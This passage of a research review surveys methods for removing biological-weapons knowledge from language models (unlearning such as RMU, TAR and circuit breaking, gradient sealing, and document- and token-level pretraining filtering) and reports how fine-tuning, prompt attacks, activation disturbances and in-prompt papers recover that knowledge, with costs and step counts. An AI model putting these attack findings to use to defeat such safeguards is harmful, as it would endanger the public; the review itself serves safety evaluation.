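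The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TAR for 750 rounds, then tried up to 26 fine-tuning attacks on it, most of them 500 steps long. The undefended model scored 70.5% on WMDP biology. A model unlearned with RMU scored 31.2% before the attacks and 64.9% on average after them, while the TAR model went from 28.1% to 35.2%. The TAR model's cybersecurity score rose from 23.6% to 28.6%, and its chemistry score did not recover at all.

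Accuracy on MMLU subjects outside the target area fell much more than with RMU, by 10.6 percentage points on average and by 12.6 for the biology model. Resistance was less reliable against attacks that train only a small number of added parameters, and against some learning rates that the simulated attacker had not used.

### Removed or hidden?

If an unlearned model recovers after fine-tuning on hazardous text, the fine-tuning may have uncovered old knowledge or taught it afresh. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to distinguish the two. By their strict standard, a model has lost the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 only if its weights after unlearning would have been the same had the true year been 1949. Formally, if Y is the answer to a question and U(θ) the weights after unlearning,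 the mutual information I(U(θ); Y), which measures how much information one gives about the other, must be zero.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it. They collected facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then fine-tuned the model on four-fifths of the facts (628 questions, up to six times over) and tested it on the 157 they had held back. Any improvement on those must come from knowledge still in the weights. As a check, they did the same with invented birthdays that a model had never seen, and it got at most 31.2% of the held-back ones right.

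The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which raises the ordinary training loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. Three of the four question sets covered knowledge from pretraining, namely historical dates, MMLU subjects and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. On all three, for every method, fine-tuning could restore the unlearned model to at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same fine-tuning.

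This ratio somewhat overstates the attacker's success, since guessing alone earns 25%. If the original model scored 65%, a recovery of 88% would mean a score of 57%, or still about four-fifths of the original margin over guessing. Deeb and Roger also increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the material to be kept dropped to 25%, but the attack still recovered the unlearned dates.

The test is harder to apply to skills. Practising one part of programming helps with the rest, so it is difficult to find independent items to hold back.

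### Sixteen steps of fine-tuning

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared eight unlearning methods on the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the same biology material to remove. They attacked each unlearned model in eleven ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and six changed the activations or the weights. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. These are the results for the three methods described above, with WMDP biology scores in per cent and MT-Bench rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

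| Method | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 | 0.68 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 54 | 0.12 |

Circuit breaking had the best balance of unlearning and general ability before the attacks, but lost nearly all its effect after them. For six of the eight methods, a single step of fine-tuning on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points.

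TAR resisted tampering, as its inventors had reported, but the model could barely hold a conversation. Tamirisa and colleagues had measured how removing hazardous knowledge affected the model's other abilities using MMLU, where the model only has to pick a letter. Che and colleagues found almost the same MMLU score (54%, against 54.7% in the earlier work), but they also found that the MT-Bench score dropped from 0.78 to 0.12, a loss MMLU had not detected. The model's resistance to tampering is of little value because the model can't serve as a fluent assistant with no knowledge of virology.

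The prompt attacks achieved much less, which suggests that unlearning is more useful against evasion than against tampering. This is somewhat reassuring for a company that keeps its weights private, but five attacks cover only a small part of what people might try. Deeb and Roger cite work in which people devised attacks by hand and extracted hazardous knowledge from an RMU model, although RMU had resisted many automated attacks. Fine-tuning may give a more cautious estimate of what such people could find. Che and colleagues examined 65 models, including several stages of each unlearning run. In 64 of them, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. When the UK AI Security Institute contributed a private prompt attack, this was true of 60 models.

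Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined several cases in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and concluded that evaluations can easily make defences designed to resist fine-tuning look more durable than they are. They advise developers to limit their claims to precisely defined attacks. Deeb and Roger found an example in RepNoise, a method that adds noise to a model's harmful representations to make fine-tuning harder. After trying many attack settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the unprotected model. Researchers still often measure success by low scores before any attack. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for instance, presents a new method that beats RMU on WMDP and slightly on MMLU in tests on Zephyr-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5B.

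### A thin layer over what remains

The usual explanation for these failures is that fine-tuning mostly adds a thin layer of new behaviour over the abilities built up in pretraining and leaves those abilities in place. Unlearning is a kind of fine-tuning, so a little more fine-tuning can undo it. The speed of recovery supports this explanation, because 128 examples seem too few to teach a model the answers to hundreds of specialised biology questions, but they could plausibly undo a change that blocks access to all those answers at once.

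Deeb and Roger reproduced the effect on purpose. They taught a model invented birthdays while allowing only the first half of its layers to change, then ran unlearning on only the second half, so the facts had to still be in the weights. Unlearning reduced accuracy on the birthdays from 98% to 35%, but fine-tuning on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate the outputs of another model that had never seen the unwanted material, which is about the best target unlearning could have. A few steps of fine-tuning still brought the unwanted ability back. Evidently, two models can give the same answers but differ in how easily they relearn an ability.

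The thin-layer account probably doesn't fully explain RMU. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, reports that removing a single direction from an RMU model's activations eliminates most of the meaningless signal. The model then becomes largely coherent on hazardous subjects and recovers much of its knowledge, but some remains inaccessible for a deeper reason.

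Facts that a model learned during fine-tuning are harder to recover after unlearning than facts from pretraining. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays and then removed them with gradient difference or wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. This fits the idea that fine-tuning leaves shallow traces, which further training can erase. Tests that use newly taught facts are convenient because the researcher knows exactly what the model has learned, but they can make unlearning look more durable than it would be for knowledge from pretraining.

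### Copying the behaviour into fresh weights

Old abilities can survive unlearning in a model's weights, so one option is to discard those weights. Lee and colleagues do this with distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). They first apply unlearning to the teacher, then train a student that starts from random weights. The student acquires the abilities that appear in the teacher's outputs, but has no direct access to knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights without appearing in those outputs.

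Distillation after unlearning closely resembles data filtering, because the student learns from material that the teacher has in effect already filtered. It should also have a similar weakness, since any hazardous content the teacher still produces can reach the student.

Training a student from random weights takes far more work than a few hundred updates. Lee and colleagues therefore also developed a version called UNDO, in which the student is a copy of the unlearned model with its weights partly overwritten by noise. They found that it made unlearning more robust to fine-tuning, both on WMDP and on less realistic tasks. They point out that many developers already use distillation and would only need to add an unlearning step beforehand. Of the responses to the tampering results, distillation after unlearning deals most directly with the apparent cause. But a developer who would have to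 distil a large model for this purpose alone loses much of the cost advantage that made unlearning attractive.

### Making the weights hard to retrain

In September 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, took a different approach, which keeps the weights but tries to block the route by which fine-tuning changes them. (This is a different group from the one that created WMDP and RMU.) Fine-tuning works by calculating a gradient, which indicates how each weight should change to reduce the loss. In many models, part of each layer consists of gates. A gate computes a number u from its input h and passes it through a function φ that is nearly flat when u is very negative. The gradient for the gate's weights is proportional to

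φ′(u) · h,

where φ′(u) is the slope of the function. If the slope is close to zero, so is the gradient, and training hardly changes those weights.

The developer begins by fine-tuning a disposable copy of the model on a sample of the forbidden material, to see which gates become more active. Training then restarts from the original weights with three terms. One suppresses forbidden answers, one preserves ordinary ability, and the third is the seal:

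L_seal = average over selected gates and tokens of max(0, u − τ)²,

where τ is a negative threshold. The seal pushes u down on forbidden text until it passes the threshold and then stops.

Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether this could keep a model from learning something new, using questions about invented authors and six models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3.5 families. The defender had some facts about each author, and the attacker fine-tuned on others. After five passes over the attacker's facts, a score for how much of the answers could be extracted was 12.4% with the defence and 16.3% without it for the smallest Llama model. For the largest Qwen model (9 billion parameters), it was 92.9% with the defence and 90.9% without it. That model's score was much lower, at 45.1%, when the defender had the same facts the attacker would use, but a rival method did almost as well, at 48.1%. The seal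 was also far from complete, as the average slope at the selected gates fell by only about a quarter on forbidden text in the one model for which they reported it.

They also tested removing existing knowledge from Zephyr-7B, using WMDP. After 125 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous biology text, the sealed model scored 34.1% and the undefended one 65.4%. The low score is weak evidence of strong resistance, because plain RMU scored 34.8% in the same test and had proved easy to reverse in earlier work. Che and colleagues had seen an RMU version of a different model reach 57% within 16 steps, and Deeb and Roger had recovered most of the lost accuracy on the original RMU version of Zephyr-7B.

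The discrepancy is most likely due to a weak attack. Li, Wang and colleagues used one learning rate for every WMDP attack, whereas Deeb and Roger tried several and kept the one that recovered the most knowledge. Until someone tunes the learning rate this way when attacking a sealed model, its score of 34.1% is no better evidence of durability than RMU's 34.8%.

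## Deep Ignorance: filtering documents before training

Unlearning leaves most hazardous knowledge in the weights, where fine-tuning can bring it back. If a model never learned the material, an attacker would have to teach it from the beginning, which should be harder. O'Brien and colleagues from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance*, released in August 2025 and revised in February 2026. They trained several language models from scratch that differed only in their data. They trained one on ordinary text and the others on the same text after filtering out documents on subjects related to biological weapons.

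### A word list and a small classifier

The word list came from the papers behind the WMDP biology questions. The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, to search 15,231 of these papers for scientific terms that are rare in ordinary writing, and then to discard those with no bearing on biological risk. They counted how often each remaining term appeared in the hazardous papers and in general biology papers, and kept it only if at least 40% of those uses were in the hazardous papers. The final list includes "filoviruses" (the family that includes Ebola) and "canarypox virus", but also "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly".

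A document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training set. This plain text search runs on ordinary processors and clears more than 90% of documents. The rest can go to the classifier, a small language model called ModernBERT-Large that the researchers fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same information could appear in a lecture or an exam, so the researchers had a language model rewrite papers in those forms. They also added web pages that Llama had labelled. The classifier reads long documents in chunks, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold.

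The two main filtered models differ in how much their filtering relied on the classifier. For the "strong filter", the researchers did not use the classifier and removed everything the word list flagged, 8.42% of the 410 million pretraining documents and 9.36% of the 89 million midtraining documents. For the "weak filter", they again used only the word list on the pretraining data, but they passed the flagged midtraining documents to the classifier and removed 4.96%. They replaced these with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared, so that the model still saw about as much science. The name "weak filter" is a little misleading, because ten-elevenths of that model's training text was filtered with the word list alone, which is the harsher method.

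The filters removed some documents that had nothing to do with weapons. Even with the classifier, they discarded midtraining documents such as a news story about oil prices during the Covid-19 pandemic, Wikipedia's entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, a French translation exercise that mentioned drought monitoring, and a programmer's question about how to protect compiled code from copying. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the error rate on the real training data because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. The word list's 98% recall comes from a test set built largely from the same collection of papers that supplied the terms, so recall may be lower on other kinds of text.

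Filtering added little computation to training. Running both stages on all the data would take 0.83% of the computation used to train the model, and the weak filter took 0.61%. About half of the 0.83% comes from rewriting papers as examples for the classifier. Pretraining each model occupied 128 high-end graphics processors for about five days, and the computing contract for all the pretraining runs cost $476,000. A developer who is going to train a model anyway needs extra computation only for the filter. But Casper and colleagues point out that the developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

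### Correcting the test

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion included many academic papers and question-answering exercises. For the filtered models, the researchers repeated a little of the data to reach the same total. They chose this amount of training because it was enough for the unfiltered model to score above 50% on the WMDP biology questions, and they spent the rest of their budget on filtering experiments.

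Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so a score of 50% does not mean much. O'Brien and colleagues tested three larger models on the answer options without the question, and the models picked the right option between 50% and 55% of the time. They then built a stricter set of 868 questions by removing the 405 that all three models got right this way.

The researchers also built a version known as a cloze test, in which the model never sees the options together. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each option as an answer to the question, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable option as the model's choice. This version has 1,076 questions. It leaves out the other 197 because they make no sense without the list of options (one has "Both A and C" as a possible answer).

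These are the scores in per cent. Guessing gives 25% in every column:

| Model | WMDP biology, all questions | The 405 guessable questions | The other 868 questions | Cloze test | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 53 | 73 | 43 | 36 | 45 |
| Strong filter | 40 | 49 | 35 | 24 | 43 |
| Weak filter | 41 | 57 | 34 | 27 | 45 |

The filtered models scored close to chance only on the cloze test. On the 868 multiple-choice questions, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. Some of that may be real knowledge, from documents that the filter missed or from general biology. Some is probably still guesswork, because the researchers removed a question only if all three models could answer it from the options alone. The multiple-choice score therefore probably overstates what the filtered models know. The cloze score may understate it, because the test is so hard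 for models of this size that even the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance, which leaves little room to detect partial knowledge.

Scores on the guessable questions also fell substantially, so guessing from the options seems to depend partly on knowing the subject. Too little training on multiple-choice questions does not explain the lower scores. After extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice exercises, the unfiltered and weak-filter models both gained about two points on the 868 questions, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points.

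The cybersecurity questions in WMDP have a similar flaw. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examines 28 of them after an attack on unlearned models. The attack raised accuracy on 21 questions, and the longest option was correct in 11 of those, compared with one of the other seven. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some of the apparent recovery of knowledge in tampering studies may be a recovered ability to guess.

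### Filtering against circuit breaking

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which diverts a model's activations when the text is hazardous. They applied two versions of circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. One version also trained the model to withstand disturbances to its activations, but the two gave broadly similar results.

On ordinary questions, neither safeguard was clearly better. Circuit breaking gave somewhat lower scores on the multiple-choice questions, filtering gave somewhat lower scores on the cloze test, and neither reduced general ability much. Results against prompt attacks were also mixed. The circuit-broken models revealed less than the filtered ones when the prompt began with 16 solved questions, but the filtered models resisted the attack better on average when an automated search looked for text that would raise the score on many questions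 at once.

In another test, the researchers disturbed the models' activations, using a disturbance optimised on 32 separate questions. This worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on the multiple-choice questions but not on the cloze test. The researchers suspect the disturbance brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. That seems likely, since recovered biological knowledge should have raised the cloze score too.

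The difference between the two safeguards was much clearer after fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned each model twice through the 24,453 papers of the WMDP biology forget set, for a total of 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. None of the ten earlier studies they list went beyond 3,000 steps. The circuit-broken models returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small part of this training. The filtered models also improved but were still noticeably below that level at the end.

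The researchers then repeated the procedure with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in place of the biology papers. Training on this harmless text quickly undid circuit breaking. The filtered models' scores did not change, because those models had no hidden knowledge for the training to uncover. A company that fine-tunes an open model on its own documents could therefore remove circuit breaking without noticing.

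The comparison between the safeguards is convincing because the models had the same architecture and faced the same attacks. The results are less clear about how much fine-tuning a filtered model can withstand. The researchers averaged the results of four fine-tuning runs, whereas an attacker would keep the best one. They also used only one learning rate, and another might have worked better. The papers used for fine-tuning may also have lacked some of the answers. *SHRED* (2026) finds a keyword from 93% of the correct biology answers in those papers, but many of the matches are coincidences, and it concludes that a substantial share of WMDP questions depend on knowledge from elsewhere. If so, the filtered models' scores stayed low partly because the papers didn't cover everything on the test.

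O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not a large amount, since anyone who can run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run costs about $50 and that reversing the filter costs less than $100, assuming the attacker already has suitable text. The estimate may be slightly low, because the original runs did not fully reverse the filter's effects. Even several times that amount would deter few people serious about building a weapon.

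The safeguard therefore depends on how hard it is to get the text and the expertise. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting good text to be the main obstacle, and they point to the $200,000 that WMDP cost. That figure is only a loose guide to an attacker's costs, because it includes writing the test questions. O'Brien and colleagues also say that nobody understands well how the effort of collecting such text relates to the success of fine-tuning on it. In a shorter account for EleutherAI, they describe their aim as resistance rather than robustness. They do not expect filtering to survive unlimited fine-tuning on good data, but they hope it will be enough against people with little data.

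Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the released models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They dispute that the models' tamper resistance comes from the removal of information.

### Information supplied in the prompt

To test whether filtered models could use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the hazardous papers. The model under test saw only the question in the closed-book version, and both the question and the abstract in the open-book version. The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book version but almost as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book version.

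This is a serious limit, because many AI systems can now search the web and read what they find. But the test does not show how far the problem extends. The researchers wanted questions that a non-expert could easily answer given the abstract, so the filtered models only had to find a stated fact. Following a long technical paper, or noticing that it omits a step, takes background knowledge that a filtered model may not have.

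Circuit breaking worked much better here. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted answering even when the abstract contained the answer, presumably because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of hazardous text wherever the text comes from. Adding circuit breaking to filtering also made the models resistant to prompts with solved examples and harder to attack through their activations. It may have helped slightly against fine-tuning, but no combination of safeguards resisted every test.

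O'Brien and colleagues originally played down the danger from search tools, arguing that an attacker who can give a model a search tool could also search without the model, so the model adds little. But a model can do more than retrieve documents. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer, some with only the internet and others with language models as well. Accuracy was about 5% without the models and over 17% with them. The models' training data had not been filtered in this way, so the help may have come from knowledge the models gained in training. Still, the experiment suggests that internet access is a poor substitute for a model that can explain what it finds.

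A filtered model can still use information it is given, which could be an advantage for a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could keep dual-use knowledge in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users, such as vetted virologists. Everyone else would get the same model without the database. The company would not have to train and run two models, but untrusted users could still paste a paper into the prompt.

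### Teaching false facts

Teaching a model false facts might make hazardous knowledge even harder to restore than leaving out the true ones does. Anthropic researchers had earlier changed a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers in two ways and mixed the results into the midtraining data. One version contained errors too subtle for a non-expert to notice. In the other, Claude replaced the technical content with school-level cell biology, often producing nonsense. The example in its instructions describes the anthrax bacterium as "a nuclear, cellular, acidic, mitochondrial virus".

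Neither version worked. The false documents seemed to slightly slow the models' improvement on multiple-choice questions during fine-tuning. In most other tests they made no difference or raised the scores, even though they were supposed to contain no correct advanced biology. The researchers think the biological vocabulary may have made the models better at guessing. They also suspect that the invented facts were too inconsistent to form a coherent false belief, since Claude had rewritten each paper separately. A consistent set of false documents might do better, but this experiment gives developers no reason to add misinformation to a filtered model.

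Training against the removed documents has shown more promise. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the documents most related to medicine from a web corpus, up to 20% of its tokens, and pretrained models with up to a billion parameters on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. At a billion parameters, this took 0.10 million tokens with filtering alone and 2.09 million with the added suppression, about 20 times as many. The suppressed model was almost as good as the unfiltered one at predicting general text, but slightly worse at biology than the model trained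 with filtering alone.

The figure for filtering alone equals about three steps of O'Brien and colleagues' attack, yet their filtered models were still below the baseline after 10,000 steps. Part of the difference probably comes from the measure, since a model can get better at predicting medical prose by learning its vocabulary and style, while a test question usually requires a particular fact. The medical experiment also used much smaller models and removed a broader subject. Still, the result is a reason not to treat resistance to 10,000 steps as a general property of filtering.

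### From test scores to real misuse

The experiments show that filtering can keep a mid-sized model from learning much of what WMDP tests. To conclude that filtering would also stop someone from getting real help with a weapon, we have to assume that WMDP measures the knowledge that person would need and that larger models would respond to filtering in the same way.

The filter had an advantage on WMDP that it would not have against a real threat. The researchers built it from the papers behind the test questions, so they knew almost exactly what to remove. A developer would have to decide which parts of biology are dangerous without test questions as a guide, and experts would disagree about the borderline cases. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes more generally that lower WMDP scores do not demonstrate that a method has completely or robustly removed a hazardous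 ability.

High scores on knowledge tests, by contrast, may exaggerate how much a model helps with laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory, some with help from language models. The models helped people get started and get further through the procedures, but did not significantly increase the share who finished a core set of tasks. If lack of knowledge is not what holds novices back, removing knowledge from a model may prevent less harm than the drop in WMDP scores suggests. Removing it could matter more for people who have laboratory skills but lack particular facts, though neither the trial nor *Deep Ignorance* tested that. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and current ones are much more capable.

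The models in *Deep Ignorance* were weak even for their size. The unfiltered one scored 53% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, compared with 72% for Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly larger but was trained on far more text. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of 78% to 86% for four open-weight models that are more capable. Those scores are about twice as far above the guessing rate as the unfiltered model's, and no experiment here shows that a filter would remove the same share of that margin.

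A filter also makes more mistakes when there is more training data. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on about 17 trillion tokens, some 30 times as many as these models. If hazardous text were equally common in its data and a filter missed the same share, 30 times as much would get through. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models, which tend to learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. They also ask whether a model could work out the missing knowledge from the harmless material that remains. This is a greater worry for models that reason well than for the ones O'Brien and colleagues trained, which had no training as assistants and were tested only on short questions.

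The evidence so far is that filtering has a larger effect as models grow, at least at modest sizes. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found this for language models, but caution that the trend could reverse once models are capable enough to learn from the few samples a filter misses. Maiwald and colleagues found the same pattern in protein language models, which learn to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. The larger the model, the further the filtered version fell behind on viral proteins, mainly because the unfiltered version improved so much with size. Performance on other proteins hardly changed.

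Restoring the lost performance also took more computing for larger filtered models. But further training on the missing proteins brought back nearly all of it at every model size, and cost no more than about $80 for the largest model.

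## Filtering single tokens instead of whole documents

The filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed whole documents, so they could discard an entire article on basketball because it mentioned a pandemic in passing. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, released in January 2026, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tested the idea of removing only the hazardous words and keeping the rest. They could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they removed medicine as a stand-in and tried to keep everything else, especially biology, the most closely related subject. Their definition of medicine included symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology, but not psychiatry, public health or non-medical genetics.

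Radford already had reason to think that short passages matter. GPT-2, a language model he helped create in 2019, learned some basic French from English documents that contained only occasional French phrases.

### Loss masking and token removal

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering tokens. One, loss masking, leaves the medical tokens in the text but excludes them from the training loss. Suppose a document contains the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter and went to lunch", and a classifier marks "inserted the catheter" as medical. The model isn't trained to predict those three words, but it still reads them when it learns to predict "and went to lunch". It may therefore learn something about catheters from the words that tend to follow mentions of them.

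Token removal closes this gap by also replacing each medical token with the same placeholder. The model receives only placeholders between "The nurse" and "and went to lunch", so it learns nothing about catheters from this sentence, but the remaining text makes less sense.

The argument for filtering single tokens is that medical text is scattered throughout the training data, a collection of educational web pages called FineWeb-Edu. About 77% of the documents contain at least one medical token. A news story about hydroponic vegetables, for example, mentions salmonella in passing. A developer would have to discard all of these documents to remove every medical token. The researchers' document classifier flagged 18% of documents. Only half the tokens it discarded were medical, and it still missed medical passages in documents that were mostly about something else.

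Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering by varying the thresholds of both classifiers to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens, then training a 521-million-parameter model on each version of the data. At the same loss on medical text, the models trained with token filtering had a lower loss on biology than those trained with document filtering.

### Labels from a sparse autoencoder

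A token filter needs a label for every token, and having people label millions of tokens would be expensive. Rathi and Radford got their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a language model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active on any one token. Many of these features correspond to recognisable subjects. The researchers used an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

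The researchers used one of Anthropic's Claude models to describe each feature and another to identify which descriptions were medical. After they discarded features with unreliable descriptions, 600 medical ones remained. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it (four standard deviations above their average). They required two because a general health feature might also respond to ordinary biochemistry. They then extended the label to any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature was active, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified. This lets the filter catch the whole phrase "insert the catheter" instead of only the last word.

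Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole training set would have taken too much compute, so the researchers labelled a sample and trained a smaller classifier to predict the labels. They trained it on 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical. The classifier uses two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, because the words on both sides may show whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program. It had an F1 score of 0.894 on web documents, compared with 0.812 for a classifier built the same way on ModernBERT-Large, the model that O'Brien and colleagues used for their document filter. Classifying a token takes the same amount of compute regardless of the size of the model being trained, so the filter uses a smaller share of the total compute as models grow.

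An existing autoencoder might not have suitable features for a hazardous subject, so Rathi and Radford also tried giving every token the label of the document or sentence it came from. Classifiers trained on these cruder labels still learned to pick out individual medical tokens. The resulting filters were only slightly worse, although the difference grew with model size.

All these methods detect text about a subject, which is only a proxy for text that teaches the unwanted ability. Some tokens may teach a model a good deal of medicine without looking medical, and the filter would not remove them.

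### A 7,000-fold slowdown

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the effect of filtering in terms of computation. They plotted the medical loss of unfiltered models against the computation used to train them, then found the point on this curve where an unfiltered model was as bad at predicting medical text as the filtered one. The slowdown is

computation used for the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss.

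The largest models trained with token removal were about as good at predicting medical text as unfiltered models trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

These models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so doubling the parameters also doubled the text and roughly quadrupled the computation. A 30-fold reduction in computation therefore corresponds to a model about 5.5 times smaller, with some 330 million parameters, and a 7,000-fold reduction to one about 84 times smaller, with some 22 million. The main experiments started at 61 million parameters, so the 7,000-fold figure probably relies on extending the curve beyond the measured points and is less certain than the 30-fold one.

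Slowdowns also look more dramatic than the underlying differences in loss, because loss falls very slowly as computation grows. If loss were proportional to computation to the power of −0.05, for example, a 30-fold slowdown would mean a loss 19% higher, and a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss 56% higher.

The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filter. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) saw a similar trend in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* when they removed documents on cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language from the training data of models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that large models lose more because more of their improvement on a specialist subject comes from knowledge of the subject itself, whereas small models improve mostly by learning general features of language, which they can get from any text.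 They trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion parameters and above.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering was about ten times less effective when they left the first 40% of training unfiltered. A developer who filters only the midtraining data can therefore expect much weaker results.

### Medical questions, biology and everything else

A model can have a high loss on medical text and still have medical knowledge. If training never rewards the model for producing the word "catheter", it will give that word a tiny probability everywhere, which raises the loss. In similar experiments, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, correct the probabilities of individual tokens before measuring the loss. Rathi and Radford checked their results by asking the 1.8-billion-parameter models questions.

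The filtered models scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The researchers also asked common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. Models trained with token filtering answered correctly at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, while document filtering had a smaller effect. The unfiltered model correctly explained that adults usually get botulism from contaminated food. The document-filtered model also mentioned food but named the wrong organisms and toxins. The model trained with loss masking attributed botulism to "bullying, peer pressure, and social media", and the one trained with token removal described it as a kind of cell division.

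These answers are useless to someone seeking medical knowledge, but they are also confidently wrong. A developer who filters a subject this thoroughly would want the model to decline questions about it.

Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions and had no noticeable effect on other sciences or the humanities. Glarou and Jaggi give a less favourable picture of the cost to biology. They ran both kinds of filter on medicine with their own models, and at about a billion parameters each filter removed 20% of tokens. They measured the loss on the correct answers to test questions, which rises as a model finds those answers less likely:

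| | Rise in loss, medicine | Rise in loss, biology |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| Token removal | 3.04 | 1.01 |

Token removal was 2.4 times as damaging to medicine as document removal, but also 2.3 times as damaging to biology, which gives little sign that it is more selective. A developer who switches from document removal to token removal at the same removal rate should expect to lose more biology. This doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford, who compared filters with the same effect on medical text.

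In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, token removal also slightly raised the loss on general text, while document filtering slightly lowered it. One likely reason is that a document filter replaces what it removes with other text, whereas a hidden token still uses computation even though the model learns nothing from it.

### Fine-tuning the knowledge back in

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their filtered models on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. For comparison, they applied RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on a chosen subject, to unfiltered models. They tried several learning rates for each model and kept the one that reached the target fastest.

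At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. Loss masking took 3 times as many, and document filtering 1.5 times as many. RMU started with by far the highest medical loss, about three times that of token removal, but most of the difference disappeared within a few steps.

The narrow gap between RMU and document filtering is surprising after *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering far outlasted unlearning-style safeguards. Shilov and colleagues also found a larger gap. They removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, and undoing RMU took 13 million tokens of biology text. Undoing a filter that had removed only biology articles took 85 million, and undoing one that had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science took 92 million. The experiments differ in subject, model size and training data, so it is hard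 to say which difference matters most. Document filtering beat unlearning each time, but its lead varies too much to give as a single number.

Every method became easier to undo as models grew, in the sense that recovery took a smaller share of the computation used for pretraining. RMU weakened fastest. This sounds like bad news for filtering large models, but part of it follows from the way Rathi and Radford measured recovery. Their larger models trained on more text, so a fixed amount of fine-tuning was a smaller share of the total. Glarou and Jaggi report the number of tokens needed for recovery, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. The shares below assume 20 pretraining tokens per parameter, as in their experiments:

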